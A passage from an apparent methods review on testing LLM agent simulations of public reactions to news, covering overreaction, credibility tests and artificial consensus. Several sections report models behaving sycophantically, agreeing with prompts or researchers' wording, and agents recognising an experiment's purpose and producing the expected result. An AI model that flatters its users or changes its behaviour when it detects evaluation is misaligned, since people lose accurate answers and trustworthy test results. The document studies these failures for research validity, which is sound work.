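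Composta and colleagues evaluated changes of opinion by comparing the agents' scores with the Friedkin–Johnsen formula from the opening section, applied to the same network, rather than with data on real Italians. Opinions tended to move towards neutral in both, although the agents' opinions changed in sudden jumps and the formula's changed gradually. This shows that the language model sometimes behaves like a well-known equation. Repeated polls on the four issues could have tested whether Italian voters also became more neutral during the campaign, which this comparison can't establish.

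The simulation also included no outside events. Composta and colleagues suggest adding crises, scandals and major statements as a next step. They consider such simulations far from ready to make quantitative predictions about how people interact online.

### The average gets more attention than the spread

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies published between 2023 and 2025. Fourteen compared their results with some form of human evidence, and all fourteen checked the average. Only nine checked how much individuals varied, and seven of those found less variation among agents than among people. The reviewers chose studies from leading conferences and highly cited papers, so practice across the field may well be worse.

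Checking variation matters most when a study's question depends strongly on differences between people, such as how opinion becomes polarised. Wu and colleagues classed nine of the studies this way, but only four of the nine checked both the average and the variation. *S³*, the 2023 system that predicted attitudes to nuclear energy, was among those that checked only the average.

One reviewed study used a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did, a difference that a comparison of averages would not have shown.

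In a news-shock simulation, the missing variation can change the practical conclusion. Suppose attitudes to a new law follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and only people above 0.8 are angry enough to march. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 55 people in 1,000 would march. A simulated population with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.25 would match every poll of average opinion, but fewer than one in 1,000 would march, so the simulation would not predict the protest.

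Reporting the standard deviation catches this error but can miss others. Suppose one population is split evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, and another has three quarters of people at 0 and an eighth at each end of the scale. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the first is divided into two camps while the second is mostly indifferent, and the same news would probably affect them very differently. The *earth mover's distance* distinguishes them. It measures how far, on average, people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is 0.5.

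Berjawi and colleagues report this distance alongside their other measures. For the COVID-19 tweets, the language model halved the error for individual users, but its earth mover's distance was 0.29 ± 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the best formula. This difference is too small to show that the language model did any better on the overall distribution of opinion.

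## Testing whether agents accept news too readily

Comparing a simulated population with polls can show that it reacted too strongly to the news, but not why. At least four faults produce the same exaggerated curve, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Four causes of an overreaction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever it is shown or whoever addresses it. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) define it more narrowly, as alignment with beliefs that a user implies, even when these contradict the facts or sound reasoning. A news-shock simulation has no such user, but the article often appears in the prompt where a chatbot would receive a user's message. The model may therefore agree with the article as it would with a user.

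A model can also overreact because it treats any text in its prompt as reliable, regardless of the apparent source. Developers train models to answer from the documents they receive, which is useful for office assistants but can make simulated newspaper readers too trusting. Or the model may infer the experiment's purpose and produce the expected result, as human volunteers sometimes do. Finally, the agents may react reasonably to an article that most people would never have read.

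Each cause responds to a different change in the set-up.

| Cause | Change to make | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Say that the sender agrees with the article, then that the sender rejects it | Agents' opinions follow the sender's |
| Trust in the prompt | Weaken the evidence or the source | The reaction barely shrinks |
| Guessing the purpose | Hide the opinion question among unrelated ones | The reaction shrinks |
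| Forced attention | Let agents skip the article | The average reaction shrinks, but those who still read it react as before |

Survey experiments help to identify forced attention because their participants, like the agents, have to read the text. If the agents' opinions shift as much as those participants' but more than the general public's, the problem is how the program delivers the news.

Sycophancy may also grow during a run. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study of 38 people's conversations with language models over two weeks. The models often agreed more when they had context about the user. An agent's memory is a different kind of context, but the tests are worth repeating late in a run.

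### Some models accept too little

Not every model is too easily persuaded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite replies, and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

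The models misjudged about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Half of the replies had succeeded with the real posters, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted too many replies, and the 72-billion-parameter version too few. A researcher therefore has to test the model that will play the agents, because another model, even one from the same family, may err in the opposite direction.

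Some of the apparent gullibility may come from errors in the human data, because posters may not have read some of the unmarked replies. The wording of the task also matters. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to persuade.

The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or a cited authority, and less to emotional appeals. They were more persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more persuaded by replies that added new material. A model could therefore accept the same share of news reports as people do while accepting different reports.

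### Twenty years of news about China

The most detailed study of overreaction to news is Sukiennik and colleagues' simulation of American attitudes to China, introduced in the section on delivering the news. They ran it with an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, Qwen3-14b, and compared the agents' yearly survey answers with Pew's polls.

With the original articles, the agents were far too negative, and GPT-4o's average error was 28.9%. The researchers then tried three changes to the news.

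In one version, a model acting as an editor rewrote each article without emotional or provocative language. Fifty human readers generally agreed that the rewritten articles were more factual. Using them reduced the error for GPT-4o, but by less than adding a critic did, and the researchers conclude that slanted wording explains only a modest part of the negativity. But rewriting can't change which events newspapers cover. More than 80% of the articles came from British outlets, including 41% from the *Guardian*, so the agents' news differed from what most Americans read.

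In another version, a second model checked the articles for double standards, missing context and unsupported claims, and the agents read its comments alongside the original text. This version had the lowest error with both GPT-4o (14.3%) and Qwen (24.9%).

One instruction in the published prompt probably made the overreaction worse. The prompt for updating an agent's score on a topic included the rule "you cannot keep the same value as before", so the agent had to change its score even if it decided that a story was unimportant. The rule doesn't specify a direction, but when most of the news is bad, most of the forced changes will be downward. Anyone reusing this design should remove the rule before looking for subtler causes.

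The agents did distinguish between kinds of news. Articles on politics and the economy lowered their opinions of China most, while those on technology, culture and sport raised them. Their opinions therefore didn't simply fall whenever the word "China" appeared.

The researchers also checked whether simulated opinion changed direction when real opinion did. Both models matched downturns much better than recoveries. Over the four versions of the experiment (the original articles and the three changes), GPT-4o matched 8 downturns in the exact year and 15 when a match could be a year early or late. Qwen matched 10 and 17. The one-year allowance is generous, because random noise would match about 87% of real turning points under that rule, and a third of them in the exact year. But noise would match recoveries as often as downturns, so it doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is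 that newspapers report a quarrel between governments more prominently than a gradual improvement.

### What the critic changes

Sukiennik and colleagues argue that the critic makes the agents more human, because people check what they read against what they already know. But the agents may instead accept the critic's comments as readily as they accept the articles, so that the two errors cancel out. The critic is prompted to give an alternative view that could "offset the bias" in the articles, which is consistent with this second explanation.

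Matching the polls can't show whether agents accept news too readily. In the invented example below, people respond to a well-supported article and dismiss a poorly supported one, while the agents respond equally to both. The critic raises every response by 0.10.

| Article | People | Agents | Agents with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Poorly supported | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
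| Average | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

With the critic, the average response is exactly right, but the agents still can't tell a good article from a bad one, and their response to the good article has become less accurate.

Two of the study's results suggest that the critic mostly pushed opinions upward rather than improving the agents' judgement. GPT-4o's curves had similar slopes in all four versions and differed mainly in height, as they would if the critic added a roughly constant amount. With the critic, the agents also matched few downturns in the exact year, though they matched many within a year of it. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that the agents were reasoning their way out of negative opinions that the news justified.

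A direct test would give agents strong and weak articles on the same subject, with and without the critic. If the critic improves their judgement, its comments should reduce the response to the weak articles much more than to the strong ones. A press office that only needs an accurate average could use the critic even if it reduces both responses by similar amounts, but a reduction tuned to news about China may be too large or too small for other news.

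### Swapping the two countries

In the third version, the researchers swapped the United States and China throughout the articles, so the simulated Americans read about their own country doing what China had done. The swap reduced GPT-4o's error compared with the original articles, but Qwen's agents quickly became very negative, and their error rose to 51.0%, the highest in the study.

The error means little here because it compares opinions of the United States with polls about China, but the direction is more informative. Every agent was supposed to be an American, so bad news about the United States should have drawn a gentler response. GPT-4o's agents responded that way, but Qwen's did the opposite, which the personas can't explain. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that each model favours the country where it was developed. This is plausible but still a guess, because there was only one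 model from each country and Qwen3-14b is fairly small. A simulated public may accept bad news about one country and resist the same news about another because of the model behind it, so simulations of foreign affairs should use models from more than one country.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* proposes six conditions for a valid simulation of human group behaviour and takes its name from their initials. The September 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The table gives the percentage of studies that met each condition, excluding those that reported too little to judge. The last column covers the 196 studies of opinion and information, the group that news-shock simulations belong to.

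| Condition | What it requires | All studies | Opinion and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% | 81.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, and not to summary figures from the researcher | 92.6% | 99.5% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour under study | 46.7% | 47.4% |
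| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with real people | 36.1% | 42.2% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies (2.4%) met all six conditions. The figure for minimal control is approximate because it relies on language models' judgements, which matched those of human reviewers only moderately on a sample of 33 simulations. The models tended to classify ordinary personality descriptions as improper steering.

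Keeping agents unaware that they are in an experiment matters most when testing whether they overreact to news. In an earlier pilot, older models could identify an experiment from its instructions about half the time, and recent models could do so about two thirds of the time. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this problem gets worse as models improve.

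A model that recognises an experiment doesn't necessarily change its behaviour as a result. To test whether it does, the researchers repeated five published experiments after correcting the faults they had found. They chose experiments with complete public code and a known fault, so the five aren't typical of the field.

One was the fake-news simulation by Liu and colleagues from the opening section. Its prompt told agents that people show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits their existing beliefs, and told them to do the same. Removing this instruction reduced the average share of agents who believed the fake story from 56% to 33%. Agents given the instruction had repeated it in their reasoning before accepting the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. In nearly all the runs with false science stories and no instruction, every agent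 disbelieved the story within five rounds. This may be less realistic than the original result, since many real people believe false claims about science. The repeat shows that the prompt caused much of the original belief, but without human data it cannot show which version is closer to the public.

Another experiment tested the theory that friendships in groups of three tend towards balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61% of the groups were balanced. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. The researchers also corrected the faults separately. Hiding the purpose of the experiment reduced the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, varied personas reduced it by 14, and interaction alone made almost no difference. Some agents in the original version had named the theory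 in their reasoning. Part of the drop to 34% may have occurred simply because balanced groups are harder to form when agents don't know who is friends with whom.

The other three repeats gave mixed results. Agents followed the majority less often when they had to learn other agents' answers through discussion. Messages passed along a chain lost their meaning faster once the prompt stopped asking for accuracy. The corrected experiment on how friendship networks grow produced much the same kind of network as the original.

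A researcher can apply the awareness test to a news-shock simulation by sending the agents' full prompt to several models and asking what the experiment measures and what result the researcher expects. Most models will probably guess that an article followed by an opinion question tests the article's effect, so their predictions of the expected result are more useful. If they all predict the same direction, the researcher should run the simulation twice more, once with a sentence in the prompt saying that the researchers expect opinion to rise and once with a sentence saying that they expect it to fall. Any difference between the two runs measures how far the agents' answers shift to match the researchers' stated expectations.

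### Changing the conversation

Agents should respond to new arguments and ignore trivial changes of wording. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. The researchers hid a user's last message and asked a model to infer whether that user was for, against or neutral towards the AI model under discussion. The answers were right about 78% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the message the user had replied to and asked again.

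The table shows the average change on a scale from −1 to +1, with GPT-5.2 judging the stances. The average before any rewriting was 0.18.

| Change to the other person's message | Average change in stance |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.01 |
| Clearer explanation | +0.03 |
| Added supportive arguments | +0.08 |
| Replaced with a meme | +0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues report the last two changes as increases of 45% and 49%, but these percentages are large only because the starting average was so close to zero. The order was the same in another 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and SpaceX's IPO.

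The paraphrasing result is reassuring, although small individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. The effect of added arguments is harder to judge because the study has no human comparison. The newspaper opinion pieces described in the section on individual agents moved real readers by about 0.17 on a scale of the same length, so a change of 0.08 isn't obviously excessive. The meme result is more worrying because the meme contains little evidence, yet it moved the average slightly more than the added arguments did. It also pushed more users in the opposite direction.

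The simulated users may not have been persuaded. The model had to infer a stranger's opinion from a conversation, and a friendlier message from the other person could suggest that the whole discussion was friendlier. A researcher can separate this effect from persuasion by giving the agent a fixed initial opinion and checking whether the message changes it.

### Agents that agree selectively

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) changed their minds about whether agents are sycophantic. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, they had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement. Agents met in random pairs, where one heard the other's argument and could then move one point towards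 the other's opinion, move one point away or stay put. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the researchers concluded that the agents were agreeable and sycophantic. Those built on Llama 3 seemed to accept almost any opinion.

The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), bases its new interpretation on how often agents accepted different opinions. A sycophantic agent should accept any partner's view about equally often. But agents built on Mistral accepted more than 60% of arguments from partners who agreed with the statement more than the agents did, and as few as 20% from partners who agreed with it less. Agents built on Llama showed the same tendency less strongly.

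Cau and colleagues also simulated agents that always accept their partner's view. Most of these ended up strongly disagreeing with the statement, unlike the language-model agents, and the researchers treat this difference as further evidence against sycophancy. But if the starting opinions are balanced, moving one point towards a random partner should favour neither end of the scale. The result probably comes from a detail of how they programmed the rule, so the acceptance rates are better evidence.

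Those rates rule out indiscriminate agreement with other agents, but not sycophancy towards the researchers' wording. In three of the four combinations of model and statement, the population moved towards agreement with whatever statement the researchers had presented. Mistral's agents came to agree that the ship was the same when given that statement, and that it was different when given the opposite one. In a news-shock simulation, similar agents might argue convincingly with their neighbours and still accept every headline.

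Presenting each statement in both directions exposes the habit of agreeing with everything, which not all agents have. In the electric-car study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, agents' answers to the statements for and against subsidies were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.83 and −0.95. Agents that agreed with everything would have produced positive correlations. The models in that study were much newer than the small ones that debated the ship.

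Bad arguments also persuaded the ship-debating agents. About a fifth of the arguments contained a logical fallacy, and agents changed their opinions after 54% to 79% of these, depending on the model and set-up. These figures would be more informative alongside the rate for sound arguments, because an agent that changes its mind equally often after those is not especially susceptible to fallacies.

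### Five tests before the main run

A researcher can look for these faults with five short tests. Each test should start from the same saved copy of the agents, so that nothing carries over from earlier tests, and leave out neighbours' posts, so that the agents react only to the news. The table gives the broad pattern to expect from people and from agents that accept whatever they read. The human figures should come from a small group of real readers.

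| Test | People | Agents that accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory items in both orders | Small changes, with similar final opinions | Final opinion follows the last item |
| Implausible item | Most don't believe it | React as strongly as to a plausible item |
| Irrelevant item | No change | Usually no change |
| Weak source | React less than to a strong source | React equally to both |
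| Option to ignore the news | Many skip it or keep their opinion | Nearly all read it and change |

Suppose one of the contradictory items says that thefts rose near the asylum hotel in Dunmorrow, the invented town from the section on choosing the event, and another says that police found no rise. The scores below are also invented, and a positive score means support for immigration.

| Group | Order | Before | After first item | After second item |
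|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rise, then no rise | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| People | No rise, then rise | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Agents | Rise, then no rise | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Agents | No rise, then rise | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

Reversing the order of the reports changes people's final opinions by 0.01 and the agents' by 0.45. The researcher needs to survey the agents after the first report as well, because they could overreact to both reports by the same amount and finish where they started in either order. They would then seem to pass if the researcher looked only at their final opinions.

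The implausible item could report that the same hotel will house 120,000 people. The researcher should ask whether the agents believe it and record their attitudes separately, since an agent may call a story false and still become more hostile after reading it. The test also needs a true story about something surprising that happened after the model's training cut-off. Agents that reject both stories are too sceptical and would miss a real news shock.

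The irrelevant item can be the announcement about bicycle stands. It contains no opinion on immigration for a sycophantic agent to adopt, so if attitudes change more than they do with no news, the likely cause is the prompt or the update rule. A prompt that forbids an unchanged score, like the one in the China study, could fail this test with any model.

To test a weak source, the researcher attributes identical text to the national statistics office and to an anonymous post. Equal reactions suggest that the agents trust anything in the prompt. A very large difference is also a fault, because the models in the Reddit study gave too much weight to credibility. If the anonymous version still has a strong effect, the researcher can add a note that the sender thinks the post is nonsense, which helps separate sycophancy from trust in the text. Sycophantic agents will then reject the claim, while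 agents that believe whatever they read must reconcile two conflicting texts.

The option to ignore the news needs two parts, because people can skip a story or read it and keep their opinion. Agents should first choose from a list that includes sport, weather and "none of these". Those that read the story should then be able to leave their opinion unchanged. Pohl and colleagues found that agents change their opinions more often than people do, but by smaller amounts, so the share of agents that keep their opinion is worth reporting separately from the average change. Cau and colleagues allowed agents to accept, reject or ignore, but their prompt described the last choice as ignoring "your original opinion", which sounds more like giving in than keeping an opinion. "My opinion has not changed" is clearer. The researcher should also vary this option's position in the list between runs, in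 case agents choose it because of where it appears.

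## Telling artificial consensus from real agreement

Agents can pass all five tests and still end up agreeing with each other far more than people would, because the tests leave out the neighbours' posts. After a news event, a simulated population can reach agreement in three ways. The agents may have drawn the same conclusion from the same report, persuaded each other, or returned to the opinion their shared model tends to express when no persona specifies a different one.

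Shared news and persuasion also lead people to agree, but people have no equivalent of a shared model. The knowledge and prejudices they have in common are already part of their opinions when the news arrives. An agent's starting opinion is only a line in a prompt, and the model's own opinion can replace it over the following steps. This is a major source of *artificial consensus*, agreement that comes from the model or the set-up and would not arise among people.

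### Four runs of the same population

A researcher can separate these causes by running the same population four times: with news and conversation, with news alone, with conversation alone, and with neither. In the runs with conversation, agents can read each other's posts. In the invented example below, the standard deviation of the attitude scores starts at 0.50.

| Run | Spread at the end | Fall from the start |
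|---|---|---|
| News alone | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Conversation alone | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| News and conversation | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With both news and conversation, the spread falls by 0.30. The separate falls of 0.10 and 0.15 add up to only 0.25, so the remaining 0.05 comes from the combination. For example, agents might repeat the news report's arguments to each other.

This calculation assumes that opinions would not have changed without news or conversation, and the run with neither tests that assumption. Suppose the spread in that run falls to 0.42. The model itself then accounts for a fall of 0.08, and the researcher has to measure the other falls from 0.42. That leaves 0.02 for the news, 0.07 for conversation and 0.13 for the combination, which means that most of the apparent effect of the news alone came from the model.

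A fifth run can measure the model's default answer by putting the survey question to it many times with no news, conversation, personas or starting opinions. If the average answer is 0.3, and the populations in the other runs also settle near 0.3, the shared model is the likely reason they settle there.

Small combined effects need caution because their sign can depend on the measure used. In the table, the combined effect is positive for standard deviations but slightly negative (−0.01) for their squares, the variances. With 0.42 as the baseline, it is positive on both measures. The combined effect is also calculated from four averages, so if the runs are independent, its standard error is about twice that of a single average. Each of the four conditions therefore needs many runs.

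### Losing variety without talking

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* measures the model's own pull toward a position in the two conditions without news, solo and group. In each run, 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of national politics for ten rounds. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. The researchers used three small open models and three networks. In the solo runs, each agent saw only its own previous reply. Each group run started from the same first replies as its matching solo run.

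The variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44% on average, with nearly all of the drop between the first and second rounds. The prompts may explain some of this, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position. In the groups, variance fell by 70% to 86%, depending on the network, and it ended lower than among the solo agents in 98 of the 108 comparisons in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. Without the solo runs, a researcher would have attributed the groups' entire drop to discussion.

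In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a position was on the same side. In the 21 runs that ended in complete agreement, all the agents had moved to one end of the scale. The populations started out balanced, so they would have settled close to neutral if the agents had simply averaged each other's views.

The comparison with solo agents shows that reading other agents' posts caused the extra loss, but not that the posts were persuasive. Conversation can also strengthen the shared model's influence on the agents.

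### Persuasion or the model's own opinion

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of this problem. Ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 questions with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and gave its opinion, which a separate model scored from −2 to +2. The starting opinions were spread evenly over the scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

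When the agents discussed false statements, their average opinion fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60. Even a population that started out entirely convinced that global warming was a hoax ended at −1.3. Opinions also moved towards the scientific answer in control runs where agents gave their views repeatedly without talking to each other. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the model had a built-in bias towards accurate information.

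The model is now very old, and newer work suggests that the explanation doesn't hold for every model or topic. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) provides two measurements for telling persuasion from the model's own opinion. One is the *coupling gain*, $\gamma$, which is how far an agent's opinion moves when a neighbour's opinion changes. The researcher keeps the agent's starting opinion fixed, varies the neighbour's stated opinion, and fits a line through the agent's answers. The slope of that line is $\gamma$. In an invented example, an agent at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 moves to 44 when its neighbour says 20, and to 56 when its neighbour says 80, so $\gamma$ is (56 − 44)/(80 − 20) = 0.2. An agent that ignored its neighbour would score 0, and one that copied it would score 1.

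Yang's other measurement shows where the agreement comes from. The researcher starts the population at several different average opinions and compares the final averages. If the agents are averaging each other's views, a population that starts 20 points higher also ends 20 points higher, so the slope is 1. If the model's own opinion determines the result, every population ends in the same place and the slope is 0. Yang expresses the cases in between as

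$$m_{\text{final}}=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $m_0$ is the starting average and $p$ is the model's own opinion. At each step, agents give weight $\eta$ to $p$, weight $\gamma$ to their neighbours, and the rest to their own starting opinions. The slope is $1-\kappa$.

Suppose the population starts at an average of 60, the model's own opinion is 10 and $\eta$ is 0.1. Agents that ignore each other end at an average of 55. With a coupling gain of 0.5 they end at 50, and with 0.8 they end at 35. The model's direct pull on each agent is the same in all three cases, but conversation multiplies its effect because agents also follow neighbours the model has already pulled. A large effect of conversation in the four-run test is therefore weak evidence of persuasion until the researcher has tried different starting opinions.

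The table shows Yang's results for four models. The last three columns give the *bias*, the distance in points between the starting and final averages.

| Model | Coupling gain | Nuclear power | Vaccines are harmful | The Earth is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | +0.7 | −6.5 | −18.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | +0.4 | −26.6 | −46.1 |
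| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | −0.7 | −28.3 | −46.2 |

On nuclear power and three other debatable issues, no bias was larger than 1.5 points, and the agents averaged each other's views. On settled facts, the Claude and GPT populations mostly returned to the model's own answer, while the Gemini population kept its starting average even on whether the Earth is flat. Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues had used one explanation for two different mechanisms.

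Flat-Earth opinions can only collect at one end of the scale, which might distort the slope, so Yang also used facts with answers nearer the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71%). Populations running on Qwen3.7 Max ended near that figure whether they started at 15 or at 90, while those running on DeepSeek and Gemini kept their starting averages.

The slope also depends on the length of the run. The formula assumes that agents stay tied to their starting opinions, but Yang found that agents whose opinions changed were updating from their latest ones. In that case, each step moves them closer to the model's opinion. With a pull of 0.1 per step, the slope falls from 0.9 after one step to 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, after 14. A researcher should therefore test the slope over as many steps as the main simulation uses.

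The first version of this test should leave out the news, because a very strong report could also bring every population to the same opinion. ES-MAS, the simulator of American attitudes to China, showed a consistent trend from five different starting averages. Running the same five populations without news would help show whether the news or the model produced that trend.

Yang's agents exchanged numbers in these tests, and written conversation can give a different result. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote to each other for 80 rounds about debatable subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism. The final opinion depended little on the starting opinions. Populations that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, but those that started against it tended to stay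 there. With veganism, opinions tended towards support instead. The two studies also used different Gemini models, so the message format may not be the only reason for the difference. It is safest to run the test with the same model, topic and type of message as the main simulation.

### One neighbour and a group

The coupling gain for one neighbour poorly predicts how a whole population will behave. DeepSeek had the highest gain of Yang's five models, but its populations stayed divided when six agents wrote to each other. In the same setup, the Claude and GPT populations converged, even though those models had the lowest gains.

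Measuring how far agents moved towards a group of neighbours who wrote in ordinary language worked better. Claude and GPT agents moved about a fifth of the way towards the group, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents barely moved. Across 16 models, this measure correlated at −0.70 with the final spread of opinion, so models that followed the group more closely usually produced less varied populations. Mixtral followed the group in the measurement, but its agents still disagreed in the simulation.

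An impersonal number also moved agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did, with gains of 0.50 and 0.47 for DeepSeek, and 0.09 and 0.11 for Claude. Agents may therefore respond to a figure in a news report much as they respond to a friend's opinion, and a high coupling gain is not evidence of a specifically social effect.

Comparisons with people suggest that many models yield too easily to a group. In a paper published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026, Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared five models with people. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), 277 people chose between energy policies and 284 decided whether to switch messaging apps. Each option's description included how many people had already chosen it. The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices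 than the participants did before making the same choice.

Feng and colleagues then calculated how a choice would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. It spread further as the share of AI agents grew. The models answered structured questions and exchanged no messages, so this is evidence that seeing how popular a choice is can influence them without any argument. In a news-shock simulation, a feed that shows like counts could therefore create agreement even if the posts are unconvincing.

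Groups of agents also reached consensus too often when they replayed human discussions. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each participant's initial answer to an agent. In a follow-up analysis of 98 of the groups, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points with the model in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Agreement among the agents did not make them more likely to be right.

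Shao's estimates of how many human groups reached consensus ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao counted participation and final answers. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. The difference in participation doesn't explain the gap in consensus between people and agents, which stayed about the same in the 45 groups where participation was comparable. These groups were solving a puzzle with a correct answer, and groups discussing a political event may behave differently.

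### What the network changes

If averaging explained the agreement, the shape of the network would affect the final opinion. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) found almost no such effect. Dhayalkar took 73,080 measurements of how eight small open models changed their confidence in a statement after hearing from one other agent. Dhayalkar then turned each model's responses into a lookup table and used the tables to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks for 30 rounds.

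Network connectivity explained none of the variation in final average confidence for any model. The model's own drift and the wording of the messages mattered far more. For example, one Qwen population's average confidence ended at 0.30 when agents stated their opinions assertively and at 0.61 when they hedged. Populations running on four of the eight models came to believe false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

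The 10,000 agents were entries in a table, and no language model wrote or read posts during the simulation. Dhayalkar also ran real models, but with only 12 agents at a time. In these runs, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. These smaller runs support the main result, but they provide little evidence about large populations that argue in full sentences.

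Yazici and colleagues found a role for the network that is compatible with this result. In their written conversations, the classical averaging formula was no better than guessing at predicting whether agents would end up for, neutral or against. But it predicted the speed of agreement well. The number of rounds it takes for disagreement to halve is approximately

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

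where $\lambda_2$ is a number calculated from the network and the weight each agent gives to its own opinion. It is usually closer to 1 when agents have few connections or trust themselves more. With a value of 0.80, the ratio in the opening section's DeGroot example, disagreement halves in about three rounds. With a value of 0.95, halving takes more than thirteen rounds, so about half of the disagreement is left after a fortnight of daily steps.

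So the model can determine which opinions a population ends up with, while the network determines how quickly it reaches them. In a two-week news simulation, a sparse network may seem to preserve disagreement only because the researcher stopped on day 14. Running the same population for twice as long would show whether the disagreement lasts.

### Similar words without similar opinions

Agents can also start to sound alike without agreeing. Usman and Williamson tested this with seven models and 12 agents per run. Over six rounds, agents in some populations saw only the topic, while agents in others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' own likes. They then measured how similar the final posts were in their use of distinctive words, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical use).

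The feed raised similarity by a very small but statistically clear amount, 0.008 for the four main models and 0.011 for three larger ones. Its effect on opinions was less consistent. Among agents that began on one chosen side of the debate, the share that stayed there fell by 3.9 percentage points with the main models, mostly because of one Qwen model. With the larger models, the share fell by 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance. Usman and Williamson point out that the comparison can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing other posts at all.

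After a news event, similar wording is an even weaker sign of agreement, because supporters and opponents both repeat phrases from the news coverage. A researcher who measures consensus by comparing the text of posts could mistake this repetition for agreement.

### Populations that stay divided

Some populations of agents agree too little. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared seven models and found that the open ones reached consensus less often than people did. The newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol did reach consensus, partly by passing on more information about its neighbours. In *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents*, Jha and Priniski (2025) found that agents' responses in a simplified task were about as coherent as those of human groups, but expect politically sensitive subjects to need careful prompting.

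*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) provides the clearest case of lasting division. It returns to the Ship of Theseus debate with 100 agents, half strongly agreeing that the ship was the same and half strongly disagreeing. Agents using a small Gemma model kept an almost exact 50/50 split for 100 rounds, however often they met opponents. Agents using a small Llama model drifted towards the view that the ship was the same, unless the two camps were almost completely separate.

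The Gemma result is no more realistic than a consensus would be, because those agents hardly ever changed their minds. When the researchers told them how opinion was divided among their neighbours, many did change their minds, and populations with frequent contact between the camps shifted towards agreement.

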